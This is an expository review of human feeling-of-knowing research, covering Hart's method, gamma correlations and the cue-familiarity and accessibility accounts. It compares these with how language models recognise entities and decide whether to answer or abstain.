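# Cue familiarity and the feeling of knowing in people, compared with entity recognition in language models

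## What a feeling of knowing is and how it is measured

A feeling of knowing is a person's judgment that an answer they cannot recall is still in memory and that they would recognise it if they saw it. Names are a common trigger. For example, a person trying to name the female lead in the film *Room at the Top* might picture the actress's face and remember that she married Yves Montand, but be unable to recall her name, Simone Signoret. They are still certain that they know the name and could pick it out of a list. Koriat uses this example in *Metamemory* and observes that such states combine two things that seem incompatible, being unable to produce a word and being convinced of having it.

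Psychologists have studied that question experimentally since the 1960s. This work is part of the study of metamemory, which covers what people believe about their own memory and how they monitor and control it. More recently, a similar question has come up about language models, the programs behind chatbots. When a model receives a question about a person, it has to either answer or decline for lack of information, and researchers have found signals inside models that indicate whether the model has facts about the person named. A useful comparison with human memory requires a precise account of how a feeling of knowing is measured.

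### Hart's procedure

People can easily report that they feel they know something, but such reports are hard to check. Early twentieth-century psychologists relied on trained observers who described their own mental processes, and some researchers took these descriptions as accurate and complete (Dunlosky and Thiede, *Metamemory*, 2013). Joseph Hart improved on this by treating a person's report of knowing as a prediction and scoring it as right or wrong.

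Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, measured the feeling of knowing with a procedure that dozens of later experiments copied. Participants first try to recall the answers to general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. The experimenter sets aside the questions they answer correctly. For each remaining question, participants judge whether they would recognise the correct answer. They then take a multiple-choice test on those same questions (Pluto, Venus, Earth or Jupiter?), and the experimenter compares the judgments with the results. Researchers call the question the cue, because its purpose is to bring something to mind, and the correct answer the target. Failing to recall the target is a commission error if the person gives a wrong answer and an omission error if they give none.

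The feeling of knowing is tested against recognition because the judgment concerns items that people have already failed to recall, so a recall test would score them all as zero. Recognition is usually more sensitive. Of two people who failed to recall "Jupiter", one may pick it out at once while the other cannot, and the feeling of knowing is supposed to track this difference. But recognition is a noisy measure, as *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning* (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984) explains. With four options, a person who knows nothing will still be right a quarter of the time by guessing. A person may also reach the right option by ruling out the others, without recognising it. And the wrong options may be easier to reject for one question than for another.

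Hart ran two experiments, with 22 and 16 participants. In both, people could predict whether they would recognise items they had failed to recall, and he concluded that the feeling is "a relatively accurate indicator of memory storage". But Schacter (1983), in *Feeling of Knowing in Episodic Memory*, looked back over nearly two decades of such studies, including Hart's, and called the effect rather modest in almost all of them: people fail to recognise many items they said they would recognise, and recognise many they said they would not.

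In Schacter's first experiment, sixteen students studied 72 pairs of words. They took a test on half of the pairs after twenty minutes of other tasks, and on the other half a week later. In each test, they saw one word of a pair and tried to recall the other. The recognition test had six options, so guessing would score about 17%.

| | Same session | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Targets recalled | 53% | 9% |
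| Share of "yes, I would recognise it" among unrecalled items | 57% | 42% |
| "Yes" items recognised | 66% | 44% |
| "No" items recognised | 52% | 32% |

The gap in recognition between "yes" and "no" items was 14 points in the first session and 12 points a week later, too small a difference to count as a change. People claimed to know less often in the second session, so they did register that they had forgotten a good deal, but they sorted the remaining items about as poorly as before. Even after a week, they recognised nearly a third of the items they had answered "no" to, well above what guessing would give.

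The procedure also has a flaw that matters for any comparison with machines. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, imagines a participant asked to name the tiny principality between France and Spain. If she says "Andorra", the experimenter moves on. If she says "Liechtenstein", the experimenter asks whether she would recognise the correct answer, which reveals that hers was wrong. She had believed her answer, so from her point of view retrieval had not failed. The procedure therefore counts both having no answer and believing a wrong one as "retrieval failure", because the experimenter, unlike the participant, knows the correct answer. Experimenters can reduce this problem. Schacter collected predictions for every item, right or wrong, and Nelson and colleagues told participants that they had missed all the questions they were judging.

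### Direct access or inference

Hart proposed that the feeling of knowing is accurate because it is based on direct access to memory. On this account, called trace access, a monitor separate from retrieval checks whether the target is stored, and the person experiences the result as a feeling. Hart argued largely that such a monitor would be useful. Because memory is fallible, a system that can detect whether an item is stored will not "continue to expend useless effort and time at retrieval" (Hart, quoted by Koriat) when the item is missing, or relearn an item it already has.

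Koriat compares memory to a computer disk to defend Hart's idea against the possible objection that it requires a little person in the head, who would then need his own feeling of knowing. A disk keeps a directory of file names, so a user can check whether a file exists without opening it. If memory has something similar, a person answers a question in two stages, first checking the directory and then trying to fetch the contents. On this account, a person in the tip-of-the-tongue state has completed the check successfully but can't yet fetch the contents.

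Koriat describes two advantages of trace access in his later survey. It fits what the state feels like from inside, and it explains without further assumptions why the feeling is right more often than chance. It explains the errors less easily. One reply is to add thresholds. Suppose the link between cue and target has strength *s*, recall needs a strength above *R*, and the feeling of knowing needs only a strength above a lower value *F*. Then an item with *s* above *R* comes to mind, an item between *F* and *R* produces the feeling without the answer, and an item below *F* produces a feeling of not knowing even though a trace of it may remain. This would account for at least some of the "no" items that people go on to recognise. But Nelson and colleagues point out that nobody can measure *s*, so the mechanism is difficult to test.

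Alternatively, people may infer from clues that the missing item is in memory, without having direct access to it. Nelson and colleagues listed twelve possible mechanisms, six for each view. Most of their examples use the question "What is the capital of Australia?", whose answer is Canberra.

| Mechanism | What the feeling of knowing would rest on |
|---|---|
| **Trace access** | |
| Subthreshold strength | A link from cue to target too weak for recall but strong enough to register |
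| Forward and backward associations | The link from cue to target only, whereas recognition can also use the link from target back to cue |
| Correct referent, no label | The right thing without its name, such as remembered photographs of Canberra |
| Partial recall of the label | A first letter, a number of syllables, a pattern of stress |
| Wrong referent | The wrong thing, such as Sydney, which the person takes to be right |
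| Multidimensional target | Some attributes of the target, too few to yield the answer |
| **Inference** | |
| Related episodic information | Past encounters with the answer, such as a geography class that covered all the capitals |
| Claimed related episodic information | What the person says about such encounters, accurate or not |
| Recognition of the cue | How well the person recognises the question or its terms |
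| Expertise | How much the person knows about the general topic |
| Actuarial information | How hard people in general find the question |
| Social desirability | A wish not to seem stupid |

Nelson and colleagues offered these as possibilities that might overlap, and said that the evidence at the time was not enough to choose among them. One entry seems misclassified. When a wrong answer such as Sydney comes to mind, the person has reached a memory trace other than the target's, and the resulting confidence is as misplaced as confidence from a bad inference. In their example, asking which Union general defeated the Confederates at Gettysburg tends to produce a strong feeling of knowing together with Grant, Sherman or Sheridan, when the answer is Meade. Recognition of the cue is the entry that invites the comparison with language models, because it could make a familiar question feel answerable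 whatever the person knows about the answer.

The two accounts differ most in how they explain mistakes. If the feeling of knowing comes from direct access to memory, then a false feeling of knowing, a judgment that one knows an answer that is not in memory, is a malfunction. If the feeling is an inference from a clue, such errors should occur predictably, wherever the clue is present and the knowledge is missing. Dunlosky and Thiede report that experiments have disconfirmed the predictions of direct access. The case they describe in detail, by Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz, concerns a related judgment. People answered fairly easy questions and predicted, for each answer, whether they would be able to recall it later without seeing the question. The faster an answer had come, the more confident they were of recalling it, and the less likely they were to do so. People who could inspect the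 strength of their own memories should not get the direction wrong. This result counts against direct access for predictions about items one has just retrieved. Hart's claim was about items one cannot retrieve, so the case against it needs evidence from the feeling of knowing itself.

### Gamma

Comparing the recognition of "yes" and "no" items works when there are only two possible judgments. Most later studies let people rate or rank their feeling of knowing, and summarise its accuracy with a rank correlation, the Goodman–Kruskal gamma. Take every pair of questions in which the person recognised the answer to one and not to the other. If the recognised one had the higher rating, the pair is concordant; if it had the lower rating, the pair is discordant. With *C* concordant and *D* discordant pairs,

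gamma = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*).

It runs from −1, where every pair is in the wrong order, through 0, where the ratings carry no information, to 1. Here is an invented participant who missed six questions and rated each from 1 ("no idea") to 6 ("certain I would recognise it").

| Missed question | Rating | Recognised? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | 6 | yes |
| Union general at Gettysburg | 5 | no |
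| Biblical character who lived 969 years | 4 | yes |
| Inventor of the wireless | 3 | no |
| Author of *Moll Flanders* | 2 | yes |
| Winner of the 1970 Pulitzer Prize for photography | 2 | no |

Three recognised answers and three unrecognised ones make nine pairs. Australia ranks above all three unrecognised questions, which gives three concordant pairs. The Biblical character ranks above the wireless and the Pulitzer Prize but below Gettysburg, which gives two concordant pairs and one discordant pair. *Moll Flanders* ranks below Gettysburg and the wireless and ties with the Pulitzer Prize, which gives two discordant pairs and one tie that is not counted in gamma. So *C* is 5, *D* is 3, and gamma is 2/8, or .25.

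That is a realistic figure. Nelson and colleagues had students rank the questions they had missed by feeling of knowing, and found average gammas of .29 and .28 between feeling of knowing and recognition in two experiments. Gamma is easier to interpret as the share of concordant pairs, *C*/(*C* + *D*), which equals (gamma + 1)/2. A gamma of .28 means that, ignoring ties, the question whose answer a person went on to recognise had the higher rank in about 64% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Dunlosky and Thiede cite a later study that found average correlations of .35 for younger adults and .46 for older ones.

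Noise in multiple-choice tests evidently does not fully explain why these numbers are so low. Nelson and colleagues tried two tests with no wrong options to choose among. In one, the answer flashed on a screen for longer and longer until the person could read it. In the other, people studied the missed answers once more and then tried to recall them. The feeling of knowing predicted both results, but not reliably better than it predicted recognition (gamma was .34 for relearning).

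Gamma also has limits. One is that its value can change with the number of rating levels. If the experimenter had allowed the invented participant only "yes" (a rating of 4 to 6) and "no" (1 to 3), four of the nine pairs would be ties, four would be concordant and one discordant, and gamma would rise from .25 to .60 though nothing about the participant had changed. *New improved gamma* (Higham and Higham, 2018) demonstrates a milder distortion in a larger invented data set, where gamma is .904 with ten rating levels and .932 with two. Gammas from studies with different scales are therefore not strictly comparable. A second limit is that gamma depends only on order. A participant who felt nearly certain about everything could still score a perfect 1 if she was very slightly more certain about the answers she had. Gamma measures how well people's ratings separate the answers they have from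 those they lack, but it does not measure how often they claim to know what they do not. The same is true of AUROC, the closely related score that researchers use for language models.

People act on these judgments whether or not they are accurate. In both experiments by Nelson and colleagues, people spent longer on a question before giving up or answering wrongly when they felt more strongly that they knew the answer, but the time they spent had no reliable relation to whether they could later recognise it. The link with the feeling was clear when they gave no answer and absent when they gave a wrong one. Koriat describes a game that he and Morris Goldsmith devised, in which students won a shekel for each correct answer, lost one for each wrong answer, and could skip any question. Students' confidence in an answer predicted whether they volunteered it, with a gamma of .97. They relied on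 confidence just as much for questions where it barely predicted whether they were correct, and would have lost a lot of money on them.

### Answering and abstaining in a language model

A language model has to make the same choice as the students on every question, but it does so by a different mechanism. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each token that could come next. A program then picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time.

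A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each token has a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and each layer adds to that vector, partly by drawing in information from earlier tokens. These vectors are the model's internal activity. The layers run in a fixed order, so for any one token an earlier layer can affect a later one but not the reverse. The order of these steps is therefore known, whereas psychologists mostly have to infer the order of mental events from reaction times.

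Single numbers in a vector seldom mean anything by themselves. Researchers look instead for features: directions in the space of possible vectors that respond to one recognisable thing, such as French text or the name of a city. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each vector *x* from a large dictionary of directions *d*,

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …,

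where *b* is a constant and almost all the strengths *f* are zero for any given token. That last condition is what "sparse" refers to. Researchers call a feature found by this method a latent, and name it after looking at the texts that activate it. The name is an interpretation, and it could be wrong. Steering offers a further check: the researcher adds a multiple of *d* to the model's activity, or removes that direction from it, and watches how the output changes. If it changes in the expected way, the feature has some causal part in the behaviour, though the label may still describe that part badly.

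The features that matter most here concern entities, meaning named people, places, works and organisations. Entity recognition is a model's internal detection that a name is one it has facts about. (In older computing usage the phrase means the labelling of names in a text, which is a different task.)

Hart's participants could leave a question blank, but a language model has to produce tokens even to say "I don't know". At each step the program picks a token from a set of probabilities that add up to one, so the tokens of "I don't know" have to be picked over the names and dates that could appear instead. Developers first train a base model only to continue text. In ordinary text, a question about a footballer's club is usually followed by the name of a club, so a base model tends to supply one even if the footballer does not exist. Further training turns the base model into a chat model,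 which acts as an assistant and sometimes abstains, meaning that it declines to answer because it does not know. When the reply begins straight away, the model answers or abstains within the first few tokens, and something in its internal activity at that point must determine which. Many recent models write out some reasoning first and can try out candidate answers there, but they still end by answering or declining.

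Suppose a name appeared many times in a model's training data, but the model lacks the fact needed to answer a question about it and gives a fluent, wrong answer. A person who feels sure she knows a name that was never in her memory seems to make the same mistake. Are the mistakes alike in that both judgments depend on the question and not on the answer?

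## The view that familiar questions feel answerable

There is good evidence that at least some of these judgments in people depend on the question. Lynne Reder proposed in 1987 that people who hear a question judge almost at once, before looking for the answer, whether they know it. They base this judgment on how familiar the question's terms seem. They then search memory if the question seems familiar, and otherwise work the answer out some other way or say that they don't know. Janet Metcalfe and Bennett Schwartz extended the idea to the judgments Hart had studied, which follow a failed attempt at recall. Psychologists call this idea the cue-familiarity account.

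Reder's view went against the accepted one, which, according to a Carnegie Mellon University summary of her research, was that people search memory first and fall back on calculation or inference only when the search fails. But searching takes time, and most of the questions a person could face have answers they never learned. A quick test that ruled out the hopeless ones would be useful even if it were sometimes wrong, and even though people could search memory instead. Hart defended his memory monitor on similar grounds, but his monitor has to detect the answer, whereas Reder's judgment needs only the question.

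Koriat and Lieblich (1977) had come close to this idea ten years earlier. They gave 56 people 62 definitions, asked for the words defined, and sorted the responses into nine states of memory. Some definitions left people with a word on the tip of their tongue much more often than others did. The definitions also differed separately in how well they brought the right word to mind and how strong an initial feeling of knowing they produced, so a definition could produce a strong feeling but rarely the right word. Koriat and Lieblich inferred that retrieval starts with a cursory analysis of the question, which gives an estimate of whether the answer is available. Koriat later developed the main rival to the cue-familiarity account.

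### Judging before answering

Contestants on quiz shows often press the buzzer before they have the answer, expecting that it will come to them. Reder (1987) studied this by asking people either to judge as quickly as possible whether they could answer a general-knowledge question or to answer it. According to *Knowing we know before we know* (Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber, 2009), people took considerably less time to make the judgment than to begin saying the answer.

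The speed alone proves little, because someone might already have the answer and need the extra time to put it into words. Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997) report another, more informative timing result in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*. People took as long to answer a question directly as they took to make the judgment first and then answer. If people made the judgment only because the experimenter asked for it, making it first should have added to the total time. It didn't, which suggests that people make some such judgment anyway in the course of answering. But the judgment could still be an early stage of retrieving the answer, so the timing doesn't show what it is based on.

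Reder tested this with priming, which means showing people something beforehand so that they process it more easily later. Before the quiz, people rated how common various words were, and some of those words then appeared in the questions. Rating a word makes it more familiar but doesn't teach anyone the answer to a question that contains it. In *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) write that priming made people more likely to judge that they knew the answer, without a corresponding increase in how often they recalled or recognised it.

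Reder also found that people searched memory more readily when searching had worked on earlier questions, or when she told them it was likely to work. People therefore seem to weigh a question's familiarity against how likely they think a search is to work.

Hart used "feeling of knowing" for a judgment made after recall had failed, but Reder used it for a judgment made before any search. Paynter and colleagues concede that this may have caused confusion. The two judgments may have different bases, because a person who has been trying to recall a name for ten seconds may have noticed things that weren't available in the first half-second. Evidence about quick judgments therefore doesn't necessarily apply to Hart's procedure.

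### Strengthening the cue or the target

Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, tested judgments like Hart's. People studied pairs of words and later tried to recall one word, the target, when they saw the other, the cue. In the first two experiments, they independently varied the familiarity of the cue and the way people studied the target. Half of the cues had appeared earlier in a list of words that people rated for pleasantness. During study, people either read the target or generated it themselves, which usually makes a word easier to remember.

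| | Effect on recall | Effect on the feeling of knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Rating the cue beforehand | None | Higher |
| Generating the target instead of reading it | Higher | None |

This pattern is hard to explain by trace access. Generating the target improved people's memory of it, but their judgments did not reflect the improvement. Rating the cue made people more confident that they would recognise the target, even though it did not improve their memory of it.

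The effect of rating the cue is better evidence, though, than the lack of an effect from generating the target. People judged only the targets they had failed to recall. If generation strengthens every target a little, some will become strong enough to recall and will drop out of that set. The remaining targets may be no stronger on average than the unrecalled targets that people had only read, in which case even someone who judged memory strength perfectly would report no difference. Rating the cue doesn't have this problem, because it left recall unchanged.

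The results for general-knowledge questions were less consistent. In their third experiment, Schwartz and Metcalfe primed either the question or the answer after people had tried to recall the answer, and both kinds of priming raised the feeling of knowing. In a fourth experiment, which they designed to fix problems in the third, only priming the question had an effect. Schunn and colleagues favour the cue-familiarity account but call these results equivocal. They point out that priming the answer occasionally raised the judgments, and that priming the cue occasionally made recall less accurate.

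Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim (1993) had people study two lists of word pairs, one after the other, and judge their memory for the second list. In the first of four experiments, a second-list pair could repeat a first-list pair exactly, repeat its cue with a related or an unrelated target, or be entirely new. The word pairs in this table are invented to illustrate the design.

| First list | Second list | Lists that contain the cue | Feeling of knowing |
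|---|---|---|---|
| ocean – soldier | ocean – soldier | Both | High |
| ocean – soldier | ocean – army | Both | High |
| ocean – soldier | ocean – pepper | Both | High |
| ocean – soldier | violin – pepper | Second only | Lower |

Feeling-of-knowing judgments were high wherever people had seen the cue in both lists. If the feeling depended on how retrievable the target is, judgments for "ocean – pepper" should have been no higher than for "violin – pepper", because having learned "soldier" with "ocean" is more likely to hinder recall of "pepper" than to help it.

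In all four experiments, feeling-of-knowing judgments rose with the number of times people had seen the cue and did not depend on how memorable the target was. People also reported having the word on the tip of the tongue more often when they had seen the cue more times. Repeating the targets across the two lists did not raise the feeling of knowing, so repeating just any word does not produce the effect.

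However, one of the four could not show whether people respond to cue familiarity or to the total amount they retrieve, right or wrong, because both ideas predicted the same results. Koriat and Levy-Sadot also point out that repeated cues produced more answers, correct and incorrect, in the fourth experiment. Koriat therefore suspects that a familiar cue may raise the feeling of knowing by bringing more to mind.

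### Practised sums and their lookalikes

Experimenters don't know how often someone has seen a general-knowledge question before. Arithmetic problems avoid this difficulty because few people know the answer to one like 25 × 39 by heart. An experimenter can therefore control how familiar a problem becomes by showing it repeatedly, and can check when the person has learned the answer.

Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, showed people a series of two-digit arithmetic problems, many of them repeatedly. People had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it. They then had 1.4 seconds to start answering if they chose to retrieve, or 20 seconds if they chose to calculate. The payments heavily favoured correct retrieval, because otherwise the safe policy would have been to calculate every answer. People's choices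 usually matched whether they could retrieve the answer.

Reder and Ritter occasionally showed people a practised problem with a different operator, such as 25 × 39 for someone who had practised 25 + 39. The answers, 975 and 64, are unrelated, but people were as likely to choose retrieval for the altered problems as for the originals. Practice on 25 + 39 also made people more likely to say they knew 25 + 46, which shares only one number with it. Reder and Ritter concluded that the early judgment does not come from early access to the answer.

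Addition was a poor choice of operation because many people always chose to "retrieve" and then tried to add within the time limit. In a second experiment, Reder and Ritter replaced addition with an invented operation called sharp. To work out 52 # 34, a person adds the tens digits (8), adds the units digits (6), multiplies the two sums together, triples the result (144), and gives the last two digits (44). Nobody could do this in 1.4 seconds. People saw 18 problems over 200 training trials, and again chose retrieval as often for the altered problems as for the practised ones.

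Schunn and colleagues considered an obvious objection, that people may look for the answer first and find the wrong one. On seeing 25 × 39, they may mistake it for the problem they have practised, 25 + 39, so that "64" starts to come to mind and they feel that they know the answer. Their judgment would then still depend on something retrieved.

To test this, Schunn and colleagues made some problems familiar while giving people few chances to learn the answers. On five of every seven showings of these problems, the screen went blank as soon as the person chose whether to retrieve or calculate the answer, and the next problem followed. These showings should make people more likely to choose retrieval if the choice depends on the problem's familiarity, but not if it depends on partly recalling an answer, since they give the person no answer to link to the problem.

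The blanked showings did make people more likely to choose retrieval. The analysis covered 20 people, who each did 252 trials. After equating the total time people had spent on each problem, Schunn and colleagues found that people chose retrieval as often for the rarely answered problems as for the ordinary ones, though they knew the answers to far fewer of them (9.6% against 25.9%). Among the rarely answered problems, people chose retrieval more often the more times they had seen a problem, and if anything less often the more times they had worked on its answer. The blanked showings did not make people any faster at giving the correct answer later, so they do not seem to have strengthened people's memory of the answer.

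This is probably the best evidence that the quick judgment is based on the question. In a second experiment, Schunn and colleagues found that the effect survived a delay of 24 hours, so it was not just a short-lived result of having recently seen the problem.

The judgments were fast and fairly accurate. People took about 600 to 650 milliseconds on average to choose, and the gamma between their choices and their success at retrieval was .82 for multiplication and .87 for sharp. Nelson and colleagues found values below .30 using Hart's procedure. Much of the gap probably arises because Hart's procedure covers only questions people have failed to answer, whereas these problems ranged from new to well learned. Familiarity was also a good guide because, for most problems, each extra showing gave people another chance to learn the answer. Even so, around a third of the answers people gave after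 choosing retrieval were wrong.

Paynter and colleagues repeated the task while recording electrical activity from the scalp. Activity on trials where people chose retrieval and succeeded differed from activity on trials where they chose to calculate. The difference appeared between 180 and 280 milliseconds after the problem was shown, and again between 300 and 550 milliseconds. In earlier research on recognition, signals linked to recollecting a particular experience typically appear between 400 and 800 milliseconds. Paynter and colleagues therefore attribute the early difference to how fluently people process a problem they have seen before.

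The timing fits the cue-familiarity account, but the comparison cannot separate familiarity from knowledge, because on successful trials people both recognised the problem and knew its answer. Nine participants who never successfully retrieved an answer did not show the signal, which leaves the same ambiguity. Problems with switched operators would have helped, since people recognise them without knowing their answers, but the experiment included only 16, too few to analyse.

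### How familiarity could come first

Schunn and colleagues describe a computational conundrum for this account. Judging whether a problem is familiar also requires memory. If that takes as much effort as finding the answer, judging familiarity first has no benefit.

Their solution is a model called source of activation confusion (SAC), which treats memory as a network of linked nodes. In the arithmetic experiments, each number, operator, whole problem and answer has its own node. When a person reads 25 + 39, the nodes for "25", "+" and "39" become active, and each passes activation to the node of every problem that contains it. The node for the whole problem may then pass activation on to the answer. The feeling of knowing depends on how active the problem node becomes, one step before the answer. It therefore takes almost no extra processing, because retrieving the answer requires activating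 that node anyway.

Five equations specify the model. Every node has a resting level *B*, which reflects how often and how recently the person has met the item:

*B* = *c* Σ *t*ᵢ⁻ᵈ

Here *t*ᵢ is the number of trials since the *i*th exposure. Each exposure adds to the sum, and its contribution fades quickly at first and then slowly. Schunn and colleagues set *c* to 5 and *d* to 0.175.

A node also has a current level *A*, which jumps when the person sees the item and falls back towards *B* after each trial:

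Δ*A* = −*p*(*A* − *B*)

With *p* at 0.8, a node at 60 whose resting level is 20 drops to 28 after one trial.

Links have strengths of their own. The link from a sending node *s* to a receiving node *r* grows each time the two occur together and fades in the same way as a resting level, with a decay constant *g* of 0.12:

*S*ₛᵣ = Σ *t*ᵢ⁻ᵍ

A sending node has a fixed amount of activation to give, and divides it among its links in proportion to their strength. The receiving node adds up what arrives from all its senders:

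Δ*A*ᵣ = Σ *A*ₛ × (*S*ₛᵣ / Σ *S*ₛᵢ)

Finally, the most active problem node determines the probability *P* of choosing retrieval:

*P* = *N*[(*A* − *T*) / *σ*]

*N* is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of the value in brackets, *σ* is 45, and *T* is a threshold that varies from person to person. Someone with a low threshold readily chooses retrieval.

In a made-up case with these settings and the average threshold from Reder and Ritter's second experiment (about 131), a person has seen 25 + 39 ten times, once every 18 trials. The first equation gives the problem's node a resting level of about 23. The numbers 25 and 39 occur in no other problem, and each operator occurs in nine equally practised problems. Every number or operator on the screen has 50 units to pass on.

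- If the person sees **25 + 39**, the node gets 50 units from each number and a ninth of 50, about 6, from the plus sign. Its activation rises to about 129, and the probability of choosing retrieval is 48%.
- If the person sees **25 × 39** for the first time, it has no node yet. The most active node is still the one for 25 + 39, which gets 100 units from the two numbers and nothing from the multiplication sign. It reaches about 123, and the probability is 43%.
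- If the person sees a multiplication problem with **two new numbers**, only the multiplication sign passes anything on. The most active node reaches about 29, and the probability is 1%.

The operator makes little difference because it belongs to so many problems that each one receives only a small share of the activation. In the second case, the person feels that they know the answer to 25 × 39 because a different problem is active in memory, and they can't tell from the feeling where the activation came from.

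With these settings and a separate threshold for each person, the model accounted for 85% of the variation in how often Reder and Ritter's participants chose retrieval, and 82% for the switched problems. Much of this fit came from the thresholds, however. When Schunn and colleagues shuffled the model's predictions within each person, which kept the thresholds but removed the link to particular problems, the predictions still accounted for 54%. A simpler model, in which people choose retrieval more often as the session goes on, accounted for 71%. In Schunn and colleagues' own first experiment, with everything but the individual settings fixed in advance, SAC accounted for 69% overall and 49% for the rarely answered problems.

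Those figures are respectable, but the failures of rival models are more persuasive evidence. In Gordon Logan's instance theory, for example, people start retrieving an answer and calculating it at the same time, and use whichever result comes first. Stored answers make retrieval faster. But a problem with a switched operator has no stored answer, and showing a problem and then blanking the screen doesn't create one. Under this theory, neither should lead people to choose retrieval, yet both did in the experiments.

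### Why "don't know" can be quick

People are often quick to say that they don't know something, as Kolers and Palef pointed out in 1976. If they could discover this only by searching memory, the answer should be slow, because they would have to keep searching until they had exhausted the possibilities. According to the cue-familiarity account, they don't begin a search because nothing in the question seems familiar enough to justify one.

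Glucksberg and McCloskey (1981) taught people a set of facts and, for some questions, told them explicitly that the answer was unknown. An invented example is "It is unknown whether John owns a chair." People then found it harder to say "don't know" to those questions than to questions about which they had learned nothing. This makes sense if they first notice whether a question is familiar. They could answer "don't know" to an unfamiliar question at once, but a familiar one would make them look further and work out that what they had learned was a statement of ignorance. If they had started by consulting what they knew, the extra difficulty would be very odd, because they had stored exactly the right response.

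Klin, Guzman and Levine (1997) also studied how people recognise that they don't know something. According to Koriat and Levy-Sadot's summary of the two sets of studies, when people did not know the answer to a question, making the question more familiar slowed their "don't know" responses and made them more likely to claim wrongly that they knew.

These experiments mostly concern what people do at the start. People who search and find a possible answer must then decide whether to give it. *Cue familiarity and 'don't know' responding in episodic memory tasks* (Hanczakowski, Pasek and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the familiarity of the cue affects that later decision too. In seven experiments, people rated a list of words for pleasantness and then studied pairs of words. Half of the pairs had cues from the list. In the tests, people could choose an option or answer "don't know".

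The first three experiments involved 96 students at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. Each student studied 60 critical pairs, at 2.5 seconds per pair. In the test, they saw a cue, tried to recall its target, and then tried to pick it out of three words. In the first experiment, they also rated how likely they were to recognise the target, from 0 to 100%. The average rating was 51% for cues they had seen in the pleasantness task and 43% for the others, which replicates Schwartz and Metcalfe's finding.

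"Don't know" responses on the recognition test moved in the corresponding direction. Hanczakowski and colleagues report these rates:

| Experiment | Familiar cue | Other cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 30% |
| 2 | 33% | 37% |
| 3 | 29% | 35% |
| 4 | 48% | 55% |
| 5, recall attempted first | 28% | 33% |
| 5, recognition only | 30% | 37% |
| 6, wrong options from other studied pairs | 35% | 40% |
| 6, wrong options not studied | 33% | 38% |
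| 7, cue shown again with the options | 33% | 38% |
| 7, cue not shown again | 38% | 39% |

The effect is small, usually between four and seven percentage points, but consistent. It nearly disappeared in only one condition, when the cue was no longer in view as people chose among the options. So seeing a familiar cue at the moment of decision seems to have mattered more than any lasting improvement in memory for the pair.

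The third experiment tested directly whether memory had improved. Whether they had answered or declined, people then had to choose one of the three options. They were right 69% of the time for familiar cues and 68% for the others, which is not a reliable difference. They could also tell their right answers from their wrong ones about equally well with both kinds of cue. The familiar cues had made them more willing to answer, whether or not the answer was correct.

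Their accuracy hardly suffered. Across the first three experiments, 83% of the answers people volunteered were correct when the cue was familiar, compared with 84% when it was not. Hanczakowski and colleagues suggest that people's willingness to answer changed too little to affect accuracy detectably, and that a stronger illusion would probably lower accuracy. That seems likely, since some of the additional answers were bound to be wrong.

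The recall results fit the account somewhat less well. When Hanczakowski and colleagues combined the first three experiments, people recalled slightly more targets for familiar cues (18% against 16%) and searched longer before giving up (4.2 seconds against 3.7). The longer search may occasionally have found the target, or people may have been more willing to give answers they were unsure of. The recall test could not distinguish these explanations because it never required people to answer.

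In all seven experiments, people had studied the correct target for every cue, whether or not the cue was familiar. A familiar cue could therefore make them overestimate a weak memory, but the experiments couldn't test whether familiarity makes people claim to know an answer when they have none to remember. Testing that requires questions with no answer in memory, such as questions about invented names.

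## The view that the feeling follows what comes to mind

A familiar question usually brings things to mind. Someone who can't remember who wrote a well-known opera may still think of a first letter, a nationality or the name of a rival composer. In 1993 Koriat proposed the accessibility account, in which people use this material to judge whether they know the answer. On this account, the feeling of knowing is stronger when more comes to mind and when it comes more easily.

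Koriat agrees with Reder and Metcalfe that people cannot directly inspect the stored answer. But while Reder holds that people judge the question before they search, Koriat argues that they can find out whether they know something only by trying to retrieve it, and that they base their judgment on whatever comes to mind. In effect, they assume that if one search finds nothing, the next will do no better. When a search leads towards the wrong answer, the judgment is wrong too.

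His most distinctive claim is that wrong fragments should also strengthen the feeling of knowing, because people can't directly check whether a fragment belongs to the right answer.

Earlier experiments had not tested this. In 1973, Blake showed people three-letter strings and asked them to recall the letters. When people had recalled none of the letters, they said 32% of the time that they would recognise the string, compared with 73% when they had recalled two. But Blake made everyone report three letters, guessing if necessary, and counted only the correct ones. Koriat objects that explaining the feeling of knowing by the number of correct letters assumes that people can tell which of their letters are correct, and that this ability needs explaining just as much as the feeling does.

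### Counting letters

Koriat had 30 students memorise 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, one at a time. Each string stayed on the screen for a second. The students then spent 18 seconds naming the colours of words before reporting as many letters of the string as they could remember. They earned a point for each correct letter but nothing for that string if any letter was wrong, so they had a reason to leave out letters they doubted. They then rated their chance of recognising the string on a scale from 0 to 100, and tried to pick it out from eight strings.

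| Letters reported, right or wrong | Average rating | Strings recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 12% |
| 1 | 21 | 53% |
| 2 | 40 | 51% |
| 3 | 64 | 70% |
| 4 | 88 | 90% |

To test whether wrong letters contributed to the ratings, Koriat compared groups of trials with the same number of correct letters. In 19 of 20 comparisons, ratings were higher where students had reported more wrong letters. Recognition, however, fell as wrong letters increased in 15 of 19 comparisons. Twice, a student got all four letters wrong by reporting the previous string instead of the current one. The ratings on those two trials averaged 90.

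Koriat argues that such ratings predicted recognition because most of what people remember is correct. In this experiment, 89% of the reported letters were correct, so a student who went by the total number reported was mostly going by the number of correct letters. On this account, good judgment results from good memory. Consistent with this, the gamma between ratings and recognition was .67 among the students who recognised the most strings and .40 among the rest.

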